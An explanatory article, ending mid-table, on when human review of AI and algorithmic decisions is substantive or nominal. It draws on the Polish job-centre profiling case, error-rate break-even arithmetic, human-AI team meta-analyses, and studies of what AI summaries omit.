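# Meaningful human review of AI outputs and what reviewers know, or wrongly think they know

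## What human review of AI output is, and when it is only a signature

In human review of AI output, a person, called the reviewer, checks what an AI system produces and then accepts, changes or rejects it. An override is a decision to change or reject the output. The output may be a reading of a scan, a ranking of job applicants or a recommendation to stop someone's benefit. Hospitals, banks, police forces and welfare offices rely on human review, and many laws now require it for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. "Human oversight" and "human in the loop" mean much the same thing.

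A review is substantive if the reviewer can change the outcome and does so when the output is wrong. It is nominal if the reviewer would approve a wrong output about as readily as a right one. The two are hard for an outsider to tell apart, since both leave a name, a date and a decision in the file.

### The Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three "profiles", which determined what help that person could apply for. The tool was a points table built into the office software, much simpler than what people now call AI. Two researchers at the University of Warsaw, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, analysed it in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* after a court had forced the ministry to release the rules. Each answer to its 24 questions carried between 0 and 8 points, and a person with a higher total was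 rated less employable. Anyone with more than 22 points went into profile II, and anyone with more than 59 into profile III. Telling the clerk that the agency ought to find you a job added 7 points, and being a woman added 1.

People in Profile II had access to most of the training and subsidised work. People in Profile III were in practice shut out of nearly all of it, though they did get free health insurance without having to look for a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this loss of access may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

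Formally, a clerk made the final decision and could accept or refuse the profile the software computed. *Poland*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites early statistics in which clerks overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100, and later counts stayed below 4 in 100. Clerks mostly had no time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The procedure also discouraged overrides, because clerks had to justify a decision only when they departed from the computed profile.

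A low override rate proves little on its own. If the points table had been right 99 times in 100, clerks should have overridden about one profile in 100. The Polish review looks nominal because neither of the clerks' reasons had anything to do with whether the profile was right. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff who think poorly of a tool but almost never overrule it are probably not checking its results.

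Practice varied, however. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the computer made the decision for many clerks, while others used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. Some clerks got the profile they wanted by choosing different answers in the questionnaire, and override statistics don't record this kind of correction. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court had found a breach of the constitution. The court objected that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use, an issue that had little to do with the clerks.

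### Before, during and after

The Polish clerks had to approve an output before it took effect, which is what most people picture when an organisation promises human review. Another kind of review is monitoring, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as the safety driver of a self-driving car is supposed to. A third is audit, where someone examines decisions that have already taken effect, usually a sample or the totals.

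In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, treats oversight of the running system as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output does harm. An auditor arrives too late to do that but can see problems that no single file shows, such as a tool becoming less accurate over time or treating one group worse than another. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue for at least three layers of oversight. Their hospital examples are a radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report, a system designer who watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer who can order retraining based on patient reports.

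How much a reviewer can do is a separate question from when the reviewer acts. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use ideas from the theory of computation to sort set-ups by whether the human's answer can alter the machine's final output. In their example of a route planner, a driver who is offered one route to accept or reject can only halt the process, which they call trivial monitoring. A driver who picks from several routes determines the result at the end, which is endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver and the machine work out the route together from the start, passing questions back and forth. By this measure, a clerk with only an "approve" and a "stop" button is doing trivial monitoring, even if every decision waits for the clerk's click. Chiodo and colleagues grant that stopping a harmful decision can matter a great deal, but somebody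 else still has to work out the right decision.

### What the review is supposed to achieve

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an adequate level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign it to named people, train them and make it part of their work; having someone nearby is not enough. By this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, regardless of how many signatures are collected.

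They then set out three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. The person needs to know what is going on at the moment of transfer. The second is error detection, in which the system keeps running with no sign of failure, and the reviewer has to notice that an output is bad and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which the reviewer steps in on the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. Unlike error detection, synergy also takes into account the damage reviewers do, such as overriding correct outputs.

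An organisation that promises "a human check" should say which of these it means. A clerk who could competently take over when the software crashes may still be unable to spot a plausible wrong answer.

### Four possible results of a review

An AI output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. Imagine a benefits office, invented for the purpose, that receives 400 AI recommendations a day, of which 40 are wrong. One day's review might come out like this:

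| | AI output wrong (40) | AI output right (360) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer overrides** | 24 errors caught | 18 false overrides (under-reliance) |
| **Reviewer accepts** | 16 errors passed (over-reliance) | 342 correct acceptances |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, here 18 out of 360, or 5%. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. (Catching an error does not guarantee that the reviewer replaces it with the right answer, so the top left cell flatters the review a little.)

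These two rates let us define nominal review more exactly, as review in which the catch rate is hardly higher than the false override rate. A reviewer in the invented office who overrode 42 cases at random would match the override total in the table but catch only about 4 of the 40 errors, so counting overrides cannot distinguish that reviewer from a good one.

The number of overrides does limit how many errors reviewers can catch, though. If the staff of the invented office overrode 1 case in 100, as the Polish clerks did at first, they would make 4 overrides a day against 40 errors, and their catch rate could not exceed 10% even if every override were correct. Nobody can calculate this limit for Poland, because no one established how many profiles were wrong. The law's only standard was that the help should suit the person's needs.

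### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, sets out four conditions a reviewer needs to meet to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to stay attentive to the work. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the reviewer wants to fulfil the purpose of the role.

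Another invented case from the benefits office shows how each condition can be missing. The AI recommends stopping a woman's housing payment because it has counted a single late wage payment as regular monthly income. Suppose the reviewer clicks "reject", but the payment system stops the money overnight anyway and nobody reads the rejections. The reviewer has no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Now suppose the button works, but the screen shows only a recommendation and a score, while the payslip is in a different system. The reviewer then lacks epistemic access. In a third version, the payslip is on the screen, but this is the reviewer's three-hundredth case of the day, and they look at the figure without taking it in. That is a failure of self-control in the sense meant here, however conscientious the reviewer is. In a fourth, the reviewer is fresh and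 sees the mistake, but approves the recommendation anyway because an override means writing a report and the team's target counts closed cases. In all four versions, the woman loses her housing payment and the file records that a human reviewed the decision.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so the list is more useful for finding what is wrong with a review than for certifying that one is good. It makes the problems in the Polish case easy to identify. The clerks had the formal power to refuse a profile, but they lacked the time to learn enough about the case, and fear of their supervisors gave them a motive to agree that was unrelated to the unemployed person.

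### The case against relying on review

Some critics think the policies requiring human oversight are themselves flawed, not just badly carried out. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, so even token human involvement could avoid the restriction. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

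Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for other evidence. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. People also err in the opposite direction. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Green cites one contrary finding, from a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

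The second charge is that if review does not protect people, promising it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Green's best example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges use a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending so long as they kept their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. The judge's discretion let the court avoid asking whether the score was good enough.

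Review also shifts blame onto the reviewer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators concluded from other readings that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that accounts of the accident largely left out the designers of the control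 room and the managers who had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, an organisation that withholds one of these from its reviewers and then disciplines them for missing an error is blaming them for something they were not morally responsible for.

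### Is it the design?

One could reply that all of this shows only what bad review does, and the EDPS takes roughly this line. It agrees that adding a human does not by itself improve decisions, and concludes that organisations must structure the role carefully. The Polish case gives this view some support, since every job centre had the same software and the same law, yet clerks used the tool quite differently from one office to the next. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition, but *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, traces the clerks' oversight of the tool to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, most of which an employer can change.

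Green accepts that better design would probably help, though he says how much is an open empirical question. He doubts it would be enough, because agencies usually buy a system that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which he says is harder than making their own. Experiments can test whether people are able to do this.

His other objection holds even if the experiments go well, because a perfect reviewer still applies the system's rules. The Polish tool's rules gave every woman an extra point, so a clerk who carefully checked each sum would have found it correct. Only someone who examined the points table itself and had the authority to change it could have removed the extra point. That is work for the systemic layer that Gaube and colleagues describe, or for a court or parliament.

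The design reply seems right about much of what went wrong in the job centres, but a well-designed review does not seem enough to make every system acceptable. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then decide whether to approve its use. Supporters of better design have no reason to object to the experiment.

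## Work out whether a human reviewer can reduce errors

An experiment to test whether human review reduces errors has to count both the errors reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. Whether the total falls depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they override correct outputs. An organisation with even rough figures for these can estimate the effect before it hires reviewers.

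### The break-even condition

Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false override rate f. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is simply e. With review, the errors that the reviewer misses come to e(1 − c) per case, and the errors that the reviewer creates by overriding right outputs come to (1 − e)f. Errors per case after review are therefore

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is less than e. Multiplying out the first term and cancelling e leaves (1 − e)f < ec, which means that the reviewer must create fewer errors than he or she removes. Dividing both sides by e and f gives the break-even condition:

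c/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If the AI produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

Suppose the AI in the invented benefits office has improved and now gets only 20 of its 400 daily recommendations wrong, or 5%. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 2% catches 10 of the 20 errors but also overrides 7.6 of the 380 correct recommendations, which leaves 17.6 errors a day. If the false override rate is 3%, the total is 21.4, and the office would make fewer errors by sending the recommendations out without review. The table keeps the first reviewer, whose catch rate divided by false override rate (c/f) is 25, and varies the AI's error rate.

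| AI error rate | Errors a day without review | Errors a day with review (c = 50%, f = 2%) | c/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 27.2 | 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 17.6 | 19 |
| 1% | 4 | 9.9 | 99 |

In the last row, review more than doubles the number of errors, although the reviewer is no worse than before. A better AI makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch and gives more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly override, so the reviewer has to be better at telling them apart to reduce errors overall. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, about two false overrides a day would cancel out the benefit of review. The catch rate may well fall as the AI improves, because its remaining errors are probably harder to see.

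This assumes that overriding a wrong output yields the right decision. That is true when there are only two possible answers, such as stopping a payment or continuing it. When the reviewer has to work out a new amount, some of the corrections will be wrong too. If the reviewer correctly fixes only 8 of the 10 errors caught in the 5% example, 19.6 errors remain instead of 17.6, and the review barely reduces the number of errors.

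Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Let L be the cost of a wrong output that gets through and K the cost of a false override. The expected cost per case is eL without review and e(1 − c)L + (1 − e)fK with it, so the condition becomes

c/f > (1 − e)/e × K/L

If all 400 recommendations are to stop a payment, and wrongly stopping one does five times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, K/L is 1/5 and the threshold falls from 19 to 3.8. The reviewer who raised total errors from 20 to 21.4 is then well worth having, because each day ten households keep money they are owed, while about eleven payments continue that should have stopped. If the recommendations are instead to grant payments, a false override takes money from someone entitled to it, so K/L is 5 and the threshold rises to 95. Someone in the office has to choose this ratio, which is a value judgement that no experiment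 can supply.

### A high catch rate is not enough

In other words, the unweighted condition requires more than half of all overrides to be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related rule and apply it to seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The counts for each combination of right and wrong answers are enough to calculate c and f.

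In one of the studies, Italian radiologists read knee scans with the help of a simulated AI that was wrong in 306 of 1,548 readings. They corrected 66% of its errors but overrode 20% of its right answers, so the number of errors rose to 352. In another, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. They corrected only 42% of its errors but overrode 5.5% of its right answers, so errors fell from 2,865 to 2,090 in about 10,600 judgements.

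The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven studies. In the other four, it failed because of under-reliance. Clinicians stuck to wrong answers when the AI was right more often than they stuck to right answers when the AI was wrong (238 times against 202 in the knee study). Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. Their own counts fit this poorly, because clinicians in those studies who had been right when the AI was wrong mostly stuck to their answer.

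### What the experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed far more than seven studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the results bear directly on human review.

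Each comparison is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Someone selling a decision aid can truthfully quote the first figure, but an office that already has the AI and is deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to compare the combination with the AI alone.

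The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, four points lower than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone reached 81%, and with the AI 90%. The break-even threshold was the same in both tasks, about 2.7 right outputs for every wrong one, and only the people classifying birds exceeded it. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If this hypothesis is right, more and more reviewers will make results worse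 as AI improves, as the hotel-review readers did.

Newer work mostly confirms the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and had AI agents find and code the studies. Across 420 papers, people and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, since few experiments tested the AI by itself. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. More encouragingly, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

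These experiments may not be a fair test of reviewers, because participants typically had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition. Where participants saw explanations of the AI's output but got no feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its range included zero. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result.

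Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They looked at 39 studies that had found fault with people's decisions, and judged that only 10 had given participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the best answer. Both criticisms weaken the claim that people are bad at this kind of work, but they are less reassuring for an office whose reviewers get no feedback and see only part of the file.

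*AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but the arithmetic of review also suggests that dividing the work can help. Suppose the invented office can pick out 100 of its 400 recommendations, perhaps because they involve irregular wages, and those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors. The AI's error rate among them is 15%, so the threshold drops to 5.7. The reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%, who added more errors than they removed when reviewing everything, now leaves about 15 errors in the whole day's work, including the 5 in the cases nobody reviewed.

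### The screeners in Allegheny County

The contrary finding that Green cites comes from people doing their real jobs in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the hotline staff who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the report was "mandatory", and a screener who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. A technical fault caused some facts about the families to reach the model as zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

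Screeners sent 66% of all "mandatory" reports for investigation, but only 57% of those labeled that way by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigators who then visited the families tended to agree with the screeners. More than half of the underscored cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

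So the screeners could to some extent tell wrong scores from right ones, but that doesn't show that their overrides reduced errors. They overrode 34% of all the "mandatory" labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. For most of those overrides to be right, about 40% of the labels would have had to be mistaken, and the displayed scores were usually correct or close to it. This calculation understates how often the screeners were right, though, because overriding a correct score can be the right decision. The score covers only the family's longer-term risk, and the county expects its staff to weigh that against what the caller has just told them.

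De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions after the fact, but they name several factors that probably set the screeners apart from laboratory subjects. Screeners knew the content of the call, and they had time to check the county's own records, which still showed the family's true history. They had also learnt to screen calls before the tool existed. A participant judging hotel reviews saw little more than the text and the AI's answer. The separate source of information looks like the most important difference, because the fault corrupted the scores but not the records.

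Other work in child protection fits this reading. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomised which families' cases came with a score. Access to the tool reduced harm to children, and workers spent more of their discussions on matters the tool did not cover. The experiment compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it does not show whether the workers improved on the tool alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also cites research on the Allegheny tool in which staff reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding wrong recommendations.

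Real cases and professional experience do not guarantee good overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in one American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An office-wide average could therefore hide a few people whose overrides improve on the algorithm, and an office that wants to find them has to measure c and f for each reviewer.

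### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

Some arguments for keeping a reviewer who adds errors overall still rest on reducing the harm that errors do. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a hospital or a court might want a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the person prevents some of the rare, very damaging mistakes. This is again the condition that weights errors by their harm, and an organisation can test whether a reviewer meets it.

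Other reasons for having a human reviewer have nothing to do with accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers rarely make clear what the person is there for. They distinguish nine roles, and correcting errors is only one. A person can also give reasons for a decision and answer for it. A clerk is easier to question than a model, although researchers dispute how far the reasons people give are their real ones. Making a person answerable can turn them into a scapegoat, as Elish found at Three Mile Island, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that the law should not do this to reviewers.

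Another reason to involve a human is the dignity of the person affected. The woman whose housing payment the AI recommends stopping because of one late wage may want to explain this to somebody who can act on it. A clerk approving cases from a screen never hears her. The office could give a hearing to everyone who objects without reviewing all 400 recommendations, and claimants would bring facts that neither the AI nor the file contains, much as the callers did in Allegheny County. But people who are ill or cannot understand the letter are the least likely to object.

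The last reason is protection against failures nobody has foreseen. People adapt to odd cases. Crootof and colleagues remark, for example, that a human driver would steer around a kangaroo at night without ever having seen one before. But *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it had learnt from. And in Allegheny County, the screeners made up for many wrong scores, but apparently nobody realised for some time that the tool was broken.

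The benefits office can roughly estimate the value of this protection. On a normal day, when the AI errs in 1% of cases, the first reviewer adds about 6 errors. On a day when a fault pushes the AI's error rate to 30%, and the reviewer still catches half, review prevents about 54. Checking every case would therefore prevent more errors than it adds only if such faults affected more than about one working day in ten. The office could notice a fault with far fewer checks, provided somebody counts the overrides. A reviewer who checks 40 random recommendations a day would normally override about one of them, but would override six or seven on the day of the fault.

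## Check whether reviewers know what is missing from the file

The screeners in Allegheny County could make up for wrong scores because they had heard the call and could open the county's own records. Many reviewers have only a recommendation and a summary, both from the same system. They can check what the summary contains. If it puts a woman's earnings at 900 a month and her payslip is for 600, a reviewer who opens the payslip will see the mistake. But if the summary leaves out her earnings altogether, it can mislead the reviewer even though every statement in it is true, because there is no figure to compare with the payslip.

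Reviewers can notice a gap in a file only if they know from another source what a complete file would contain. Reviewers without that knowledge are in a similar position to the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no instrument showing the water level in the reactor core. Experiments suggest that people in this position rarely feel that anything is missing.

### The illusion of information adequacy

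*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) is about people's assumption that whatever information they have is enough to make a decision. The researchers tested this on 1,261 American adults recruited online. Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then advised its board whether to merge with another school or stay separate. The 252 people in the control group read three points for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the three for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the three for staying separate.

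In the control group, which read all seven points, 55% recommended merging. The other groups read only four points. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with about 23% of those who read only the case against. Yet people with four points rated their information as just as adequate as people with seven did (a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022). They also felt just as competent to decide (about 0.81 in every group), and each group expected roughly two-thirds of other people to agree with them. People with four points were more confident in their recommendation than people with seven, at 0.71 against 0.65.

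Gehlbach and colleagues also wrongly predicted that people would stick to their first recommendation after reading the other side. Half of the people with a one-sided article then read a second one with the missing points. Most kept their original recommendation (64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against), but enough switched to bring support for merging to about the control group's level. Confidence among those who read both articles also fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67. The researchers suspect that people changed their minds easily because nobody had strong opinions about a fictitious school. For an organisation that runs a review, this result matters as much as the rest of the study, because supplying the missing information helped.

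The participants were lay people judging a hypothetical case with nothing at stake, and no AI was involved, so applying the findings to AI review is an inference. An experienced caseworker knows what a normal file looks like and might notice a gap that these participants could not. The design also doesn't show why confidence was higher. People who saw half the points also saw little conflict between them, and this may have made them confident, rather than the smaller number of points.

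If the finding carries over, asking reviewers whether they have enough information is a poor way to check whether they do. People who read half the points gave the same answer as people who read all of them. When asked how many questions they still had, every group answered near the middle of the scale.

### Experience and warnings help only partly

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a fault tree for a car that won't start, which is a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. The full tree had six branches, such as the battery and the ignition, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

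The 93 people who saw the full tree put an average of 7.8 failures under "all other problems". They put a total of 39 under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The researchers removed those three branches from the tree they showed to another 29 people. Anyone who noticed the gap should have added the 39 failures to "all other problems", making 46.8. The average answer was 14, even though the instructions had warned that the listed categories probably did not cover everything.

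The researchers then repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Mechanics with the full tree put 6 failures under "all other problems". Mechanics with the pruned tree put 21.5 there, when they should have put 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing failures to the right place and the lay people about 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and lay people, also found that those who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. A caseworker's experience probably helps, but an office should not count on it to make up for what is missing from the file.

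A clearer warning does not solve the problem either. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) had 137 students read about six legal disputes and predict how many of 20 people who had read both sides' arguments would side with the plaintiff. Some of the students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them of this with every case. The missing arguments contained no new facts, so these students could largely have worked them out. They still leaned towards the side they had read, predicting 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's. When 203 other students watched actors argue two of the cases on video, the predictions were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7 votes.

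In both experiments, students who knew one side were more confident in their predictions than students who knew both, as shown by the narrower ranges they gave, but they were no more accurate and often less so. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to coherence, because evidence that all points one way inspires more confidence than conflicting evidence, even when there is less of it. When an AI produces a summary together with a recommendation, the evidence in the summary is likely to point one way too.

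### What AI summaries leave out

Most of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine. At the University of California, San Diego, ten physicians tried out a tool that summarises a patient's earlier notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports their comments on 147 summaries, including 71 comments of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and only 5 about invented or wrong information. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was mentioned in a note the tool had processed. Another 27 comments concerned a limit on how much text the tool could take in, which in one case restricted the summary to two notes. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Current models accept far longer texts, so they should rarely have to skip a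 note, but their summaries can still omit information from the notes they process.

The omission rate depends heavily on what one counts as an omission. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite published rates from 3–4% in controlled settings up to 47%. The high figure comes from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where 47 of 100 summaries left out something clinically relevant. In their own tests, Bedi and colleagues had one AI write summaries and another decide which important sentences of the source were missing. The share of source sentences that were both important and missing was 9% for short radiology reports and 61% for hospital discharge summaries a tenth as long as the notes behind them. The standard was strict, since no summary that short could keep every sentence counted as important, but it makes sense that a tool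 loses more when it compresses more.

People also leave things out of summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that raters preferred the AI's summary to a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because the AI had not omitted important information. A Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, rated only 6.8% of the AI's summaries as seriously incomplete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind. An AI summary may therefore be no worse than a colleague's, but it is still a poor substitute for the file if the reviewer's job is to check whether the AI overlooked something in it.

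According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tools that write up consultations most often left out patients' social circumstances, the symptoms they reported and normal findings. A benefits decision can easily depend on someone's social circumstances.

A summary can also keep a statement but drop its qualifications. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, cites findings that language models tend to overgeneralise from their sources. A doctor might write that a patient can probably manage a few hours of light work on good days, and the reviewer might read that the patient can do light work. The survey also cites an experiment in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Summaries can also change a text's tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political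 Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles. The articles supported about 83% of the sentences in the summaries, which expressed less anger and fear than the originals. Reducing emotion may improve news summaries, but a reviewer ought to know if a claimant fears eviction.

### Whether readers notice

Kahl and colleagues write that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. This is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it, because the physicians could only comment on omissions they had noticed. Planting errors is a better test. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about the same share of omissions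 as of outright errors, which does not fit Kahl and colleagues' claim, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, which covered 75 reviews, clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries.

The difference is much clearer for AI checkers. Fox and colleagues took pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, and tested whether an AI judge would give the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Their eight judges succeeded 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50–63% when it was a removed fact. They suggest this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point at. An office that has a second AI check the first AI's summaries should not expect it to find missing documents unless somebody specifies what to look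 for.

### A missing medical letter

Suppose the AI in the invented benefits office recommends stopping a man's payment because he missed two appointments. Its summary gives the dates of the appointments and of two reminders, along with the rule that lets the office stop a payment after two absences. It leaves out a hospital letter confirming that he was an inpatient on both appointment days. The reviewer checks the dates and the rule, finds them correct and approves the recommendation. The summary is consistent with the recommendation, but because the same system produced both, their agreement is not independent evidence that the recommendation is right.

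Such cases can make a review add more errors than it removes. Suppose that, in the version of the office where 20 of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong, 8 of the 20 are wrong because a document is missing from the summary. A reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to override those 8 more often than correct recommendations, so the review of those 8 is nominal. The earlier reviewer, who caught half of all errors and wrongly overrode 2% of correct recommendations, now catches half of the other 12 and almost none of the 8. The review then removes about 6 errors a day and adds 7.6.

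Four remedies are worth considering. Which of them would bring the hospital letter to light depends on where it got lost.

| Where the letter got lost | List of documents the AI did not read | Checklist of required documents | Access to the originals | Asking "what would change this decision?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the file, but the AI did not read it | Names the letter | Prompts a search | Works if the reviewer opens the file | May prompt a search |
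| The AI read it but left it out of the summary | No help | Prompts a search | Works if the reviewer opens the file | May prompt a search |
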